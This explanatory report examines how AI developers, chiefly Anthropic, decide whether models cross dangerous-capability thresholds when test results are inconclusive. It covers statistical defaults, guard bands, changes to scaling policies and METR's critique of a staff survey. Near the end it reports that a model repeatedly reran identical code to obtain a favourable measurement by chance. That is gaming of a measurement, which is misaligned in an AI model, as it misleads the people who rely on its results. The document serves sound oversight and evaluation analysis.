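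| 60% | Add safeguards | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | None |

The test is most useful when the two decisions have about the same expected loss. If the probability that the model is above the threshold is 60% before the test, the test has no value for the decision. Even a pass would leave an 8% chance that the model is above, which is too high to clear it, so the evaluator would add the safeguards whatever the result.

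The cost of a test includes the cost of delaying the release. At 20%, if the trials cost $500,000 and each week of delay costs $1 million, the test is worth running if it takes no more than four weeks. A developer that has the safeguards ready can release the model with them while it runs the test, so waiting for the result costs much less.

More trials of the same kind are also worth less when the main doubt is about elicitation. If weak prompts let half of the models above the threshold pass, instead of 5%, the value of more trials at 20% falls from $4.8 million to nothing, and the money would be better spent on improving the prompts and tools. The calculation also doesn't correct the false-clearance rate, so a developer that has promised to keep that rate below 5% still has to plan the follow-up test in advance.

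### More direct tests, limited release and outside review

A different test can sometimes resolve a result close to the threshold when more trials of the original test cannot. OIML describes a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory's repeated measurements had a standard deviation of 0.20. Multiplying this by 1.83, the 95% value for ten measurements, gives a guard band of 0.37, so a sample at 2.37 or more is suspect. The laboratory then follows up with a confirmation procedure instead of repeating the screening test.

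An AI developer could similarly use cheap automated tasks for screening, followed by a trial in which novices attempt the real laboratory work. The trial removes some doubt about whether the task represents the danger, but it is slow. Anthropic (2026) found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If either test can clear the model, the developer has to divide the permitted error between them, for example 2.5% for each.

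Limited release reduces the number of people who could misuse the model while it is unclear whether the model is above the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company would consider tiered access or phased deployment for models with advanced hacking abilities. The developer can watch how the first users behave, but their good behavior is weak evidence of what attackers would do. If 3,000 vetted users caused no harm, the upper bound on the share who would is about 1 in 1,000, and that bound applies only to people the developer already trusted. Limited release also does little to protect against theft of the weights.

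An outside panel reduces the developer's conflict of interest. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

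A panel, however, is still limited by the information in the data. If five experts each independently had a 70% chance of being right, a majority would be right 84% of the time. But experts who read the same ambiguous report will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. The panel is more useful if it can ask for new tests. The protocol should state what happens if its members disagree.

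### A date for the default

All of these responses take time, and a developer that keeps using the model without stronger safeguards in the meantime has in effect cleared it. The protocol can prevent this by setting a date after which the default applies. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, testing and the decision were ideally to be finished within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last fully assessed model.

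A deadline can lead to rushed elicitation, which makes scores too low. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were refining their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid hurried work. A developer can avoid most of this conflict between meeting a deadline and testing thoroughly by applying the safeguards from the first undecided result and lifting them only if later evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. A late test then keeps unneeded safeguards in place for longer, but doesn't expose the public to a model without safeguards.

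### What each default rewards

The default for undecided results also affects how well developers test. A developer that wants to avoid the stronger safeguards has to meet the clearance rule if undecided results lead to safeguards, but only has to avoid a rule-in verdict if they lead to clearance. The table shows the chance of avoiding safeguards under each default, for a model below the limit and a model above it.

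| Trials | Undecided means safeguards: model that succeeds in 35% of trials | Undecided means clearance: model that succeeds in 60% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 66% |
| 200 | 90% | 26% |
| 800 | over 99% | under 1% |

If a model needs safeguards whenever its test result is inconclusive, a developer with a safe model benefits from running more trials, because more data makes it easier to show that the model is below the threshold. A rule that clears the model after an inconclusive result instead rewards a developer with a dangerous model for running fewer trials. Developers do not know in advance whether their model is safe, but under this second rule, a test with little statistical power can only help them avoid safeguards.

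A regulator that must use the second default can limit the damage by rejecting imprecise tests. Legal metrology does this for measuring instruments. OIML describes a rule with no guard band that applies only if the expanded uncertainty (two standard errors) is no more than a third of the permitted error. According to ILAC, anti-doping authorities instead set one guard band for all laboratories, based on the largest standard error they accept, so a laboratory can't widen the band by measuring badly.

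Requiring safeguards when results are undecided rewards a developer with a safe model for running more trials, but not for better elicitation, which raises the score and makes the model harder to clear. The bias allowance can offset this if it is smaller for better elicitation. With 200 trials, the clearance line is 39% with an allowance of 5 points and 34% with an allowance of 10. A developer that earned the smaller allowance by showing that it had tried strong prompts and tools would gain as long as these raised the score by less than 5 points. Outside testers would still need to check the elicitation, because the developer would benefit from exaggerating its quality.

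### The objection that permanent precaution makes thresholds meaningless

If a developer can't rule out an ability in any new model, it will treat every new model as above the threshold. Critics can then say that the threshold no longer distinguishes between models and that the tests no longer affect any decision. Anthropic foresaw part of this problem and wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy that it might apply the stronger safeguards for a substantial period to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

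By February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action.

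Reporting that a model is "being treated as above the threshold" doesn't show that it is dangerous, just as rejecting a resistor doesn't show that it is faulty. Developers can make this clear by publishing "not ruled out" and "ruled in" as separate verdicts, along with the interval and the evidence that would change the verdict. Governments could then treat only "ruled in" as a finding of danger, while users would have the same protection under both verdicts.

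A threshold can help a developer decide when to add safeguards even if no later model falls below it. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content, and that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. If so, a developer loses little by keeping them on models that may not need them. The developer still needs tests to find out whether the model has reached the next threshold.

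Applying the next set of safeguards whenever a result is undecided is much harder to sustain when those safeguards are very expensive or beyond one company's reach. Anthropic warned that some measures for higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". A developer that can't sustain this precaution has to stop, find other protections or change the rule.

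Anthropic changed the rule when version 3.0 replaced the 2025 policy after nine months. Its reasons included the ambiguous results, the political climate, and requirements that it could not easily meet alone. The current version recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

A precautionary default is easier to sustain if the developer works out, before setting it, how often the test will fail to clear a safe model and how burdensome the safeguards will be when that happens. If the test would fail to clear a safe model most of the time and the burden would be more than the developer could bear, the developer needs a better test or less burdensome safeguards before the first undecided result.

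## How AI developers have handled results close to thresholds

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell from the evidence whether the model had reached the threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, at which its policy required ASL-3 safeguards. For the first time, it applied safeguards as a precaution.

### Claude Opus 4

In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports an average score of 25% for people with only the internet, 42% ± 11 points for people with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13 points for people with Opus 4. The uplift was about 1.7-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.5-fold for Opus 4, both below the 2.8-fold threshold. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 but was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4.

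A rule-out test would probably have led to the same two decisions. If the ± figures are 95% margins and the control group's score is exact, the range for Opus 4 runs from 2.0-fold to 3.0-fold, which includes the 2.8-fold threshold, while the range for Sonnet 4 ends at 2.1-fold. The control group's true average would have to be 19% instead of 25% for Sonnet 4's range to reach the threshold.

Anthropic then required ASL-3 safeguards for every model at least as capable as Opus 4, without repeating the trial. It reserved such trials for weaker models that might qualify for the lighter ASL-2 protections, so the difficult decisions were now about those models. By February 2026, the highest score by an ASL-2 model on the influenza virology task was 0.76, from Claude Haiku 4.5. This score is in the middle zone between 0.5 and 0.8, but the February 2026 Risk Report lists only the upper limit beside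 it. On the VCT, even the ASL-2 models beat the expert average that had served as the limit, so Anthropic now reports VCT scores only to show the trend.

In April 2026, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold for known weapons. In September, 16 months after releasing Opus 4, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help with such weapons. The default had kept safeguards in place throughout, but they were weaker than Anthropic thought. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers and raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons.

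### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The next difficult threshold was for automated research. Under the 2025 policy, a model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set as rule-out lines. It scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where the line was 0.6. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the capability threshold, partly because none of 18 staff who used it heavily thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also noted that the model had "just barely reached" the lines, but this is weak reassurance because a test doesn't rule out the capability once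 a model crosses its line, even barely.

Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report would meet the requirement for a written case whether the model was above or below the threshold.

Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, scoring 0.612 on the same research tasks and saturating most of the other automated tests. On a set of 45 hard software problems, it solved 21.24 on average, below the limit of 22.5 (50%). But if those problems are treated as a sample from a wider class of tasks, and the intraclass correlation between repeated runs is 0.5, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points and the upper confidence bound is about 56%, well above the limit. The limit was also for a lower checkpoint than the one in dispute. The model was therefore failing an easier test while passing harder ones, so the tests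 were evidently not measuring a single scale of ability.

The remaining evidence was mainly the survey of 16 staff. Anthropic called the case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models in the near future to cross it. The model's much higher kernel score with an experimental scaffold made the conclusion less certain.

Anthropic officially concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it published the sabotage report anyway on 10 February, shortly after releasing the model. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version. Anthropic said it did not want to rely only on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. This precaution took little extra work because the security measures were already in place, so Anthropic only had to produce the report.

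### METR's review of the automated-research verdict

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic used the same survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but it was persuaded by its own evaluations and by months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating any dangerous field of science. This later evidence became available only after the model's release, so it supports the conclusion but not Anthropic's original argument for it.

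The survey's most serious problem was that its lowest option, "unlikely", covered every chance below 50%. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 45% or at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers, because a heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that staff could accurately judge a model's effect on their work in such surveys. It also thought that questioning only the five people who gave worrying answers could have biased the result, although the summaries it received showed no sign of strong pressure.

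METR also found an error in the count. One of those five people never directly answered that the model was below the threshold, but Anthropic had counted them as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. Leaving that person out raises the upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes from 17% to 18%, and counting them as a yes raises it to 26%. The correction has little effect on the statistics, but the published statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold was wrong.

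METR also objected to the threshold itself, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. Models that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis could speed up AI progress enormously even if humans still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other sciences.

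METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey claim and wrote a second version of its review on that basis. Anthropic had also supplied unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient. The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing.

### From preset tests to a "strong argument"

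Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. One reason was the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. The old policy required Anthropic to decide which safety level each model needed. Version 3 instead recommends that, once a model reaches a threshold, developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. For known weapons, for example, they should argue that neither access to the model nor theft of its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

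The new policy also changed the threshold for automated research from doing the work of an entry-level researcher to doing the work of Anthropic's whole research staff, or dramatically accelerating AI progress. It moved concerns about misaligned models to a separate threshold, which Anthropic believes several of its earlier models had already met. The policy therefore no longer required the difficult decision about entry-level researchers, which had not been settled.

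Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 changed quickly, partly because the threshold had changed. The system card put the model in a gray zone, while the Risk Report later that month called it "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. Both relied on the same survey. The second claim is easier to support, because a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the whole staff. A reader who missed the change of threshold could think the evidence had improved.

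Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset by Anthropic's move away from "hard commitments". They could object that a company can always find a strong argument if it decides what counts as one after seeing the results. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

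Anthropic's main defence is that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace of AI development. It also says that it could have kept the old structure by making the higher safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

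These are reasons for a company not to promise to pause on its own, but it can still state its tests and error rates in advance, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic separately says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in detail which evaluations will matter. That is a reason to commit to the tests shortly before each assessment instead of years ahead.

The policy requires Anthropic to obtain outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the automated-research threshold. A model wrongly judged to be below the threshold would therefore not trigger this requirement, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review.

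### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3. In the April 2026 system card, the company said it would emphasize the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" less.

At the time, the threshold for novel weapons applied to any model that could "significantly help" certain threat actors make them. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such people more productive. It judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold because the model could not provide help comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. In May, version 3.3 of the policy changed the threshold to refer to models that can replace scarce human expertise. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic adopted it after finding that a model met the old wording.

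For automated research, Anthropic tried a more quantitative test. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the start of the recent period. The policy's limit, a doubling of the rate, fell near the bottom of this range. The range reflected only the choice of starting point, so it was not a confidence interval. The capability score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

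Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, because it did not think AI had caused the acceleration. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributed the gains to human research done without significant AI help. The acceleration had also come before Mythos Preview, so the model could not have caused it. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that effect. Several early claims that the model had made major discoveries also turned out to be exaggerated.

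The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic could not publish the details because they would reveal sensitive research. It had followed up only on claims that the model had done something impressive, and acknowledged that this could bias the result. Anthropic held its verdict "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic also repeated the staff survey, this time without follow-up interviews. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 people had given similar answers before the follow-up interviews. The questions and participants differed somewhat, but the results were similar for two models that Anthropic considered far apart in ability, so the survey may have been too insensitive to support either verdict.

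In June, the system card for Mythos 5 described the model's alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. Anthropic later corrected the summary to "very low". The August Risk Report put the risk from misaligned models at "low". Because Anthropic gives no probabilities for these labels, readers cannot tell how much the risk rose.

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a more capable model that it had not released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). According to rud.is, the rating for automated research rose from "very low" in February to "low", and was given with less conviction than before. Anthropic found that its models' capabilities were improving at an accelerating rate, but that this did not amount to the doubling described in its policy.

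### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision similar to the one about Opus 4 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level, although it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

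Both decisions treated a model as above the threshold unless evidence showed it was below, which OpenAI's framework does not require. This caution had limited consequences because a High rating does not stop development. When OpenAI placed Astra at the more restrictive Critical level in September 2026, it presented the rating as a finding that the model met the threshold, not as a precaution.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work like a guard band. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for a critical level of cybersecurity capability. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached that level, but planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

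A model between the two lines therefore still counts as below the critical level. This is reasonable if the alert leaves enough time to get the safeguards ready. The gap between the lines needs to be large enough to cover both how much a model can improve between tests and the errors in the tests.

### Criticism of company evaluation reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported strong model performance on dangerous tasks without explaining why those results indicated safety. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies gave outsiders too little information to judge how much weak elicitation had lowered the scores.

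The table compares Anthropic's main decisions on the points a statistician would want settled before testing.

| Decision | Numerical limit | Treatment of error | Rule for an undecided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, known weapons | 2.8-fold uplift | ± figures, but no stated error rate for the verdict | Add safeguards |
| Opus 4.5, entry-level research | Benchmark scores, roughly reached | No error rate for the verdict | Treat as above the threshold |
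| Opus 4.6, entry-level research | None for the survey | No interval for the survey result | Treat as above; sabotage report promised in advance |
| Mythos Preview, novel weapons | None for the overall verdict | Expert judgment | Company officials decide |
| Mythos Preview, automated research | Doubling of progress | Range for different starting points | Company officials decide |

Although the tests were imprecise, the 2025 policy had a clear default of requiring more protection when evidence was weak. Anthropic departed from that default in its formal verdicts on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 contained most of what the default would have required. Under version 3, the final decision depends more on the judgment of company officials, so the missing error rates matter more.

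Anthropic has replied to this kind of criticism partly by arguing that the best evidence no longer comes from tests. The company decided that Mythos Preview was below the automated-research threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. It published examples of the model's failures, such as inventing a software function and repeatedly rerunning identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance.

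Such examples show that the model made serious mistakes, but not how often it made them or whether a human researcher would have made fewer. Anthropic could have drawn a random sample of real research tasks, had graders score the model's and junior researchers' work without knowing whose it was, and set a margin before seeing the grades. That would have turned the staff's experience into evidence that outsiders could check.

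The companies also deserve some credit for what they disclose. thezvi (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to publish. Many of the weaknesses described here, including the changed survey answers and the uncertain acceleration estimate, are public because Anthropic reported them. Judging companies only by the flaws they admit would reward those that publish less, so a regulator would need to require the same information from all of them.
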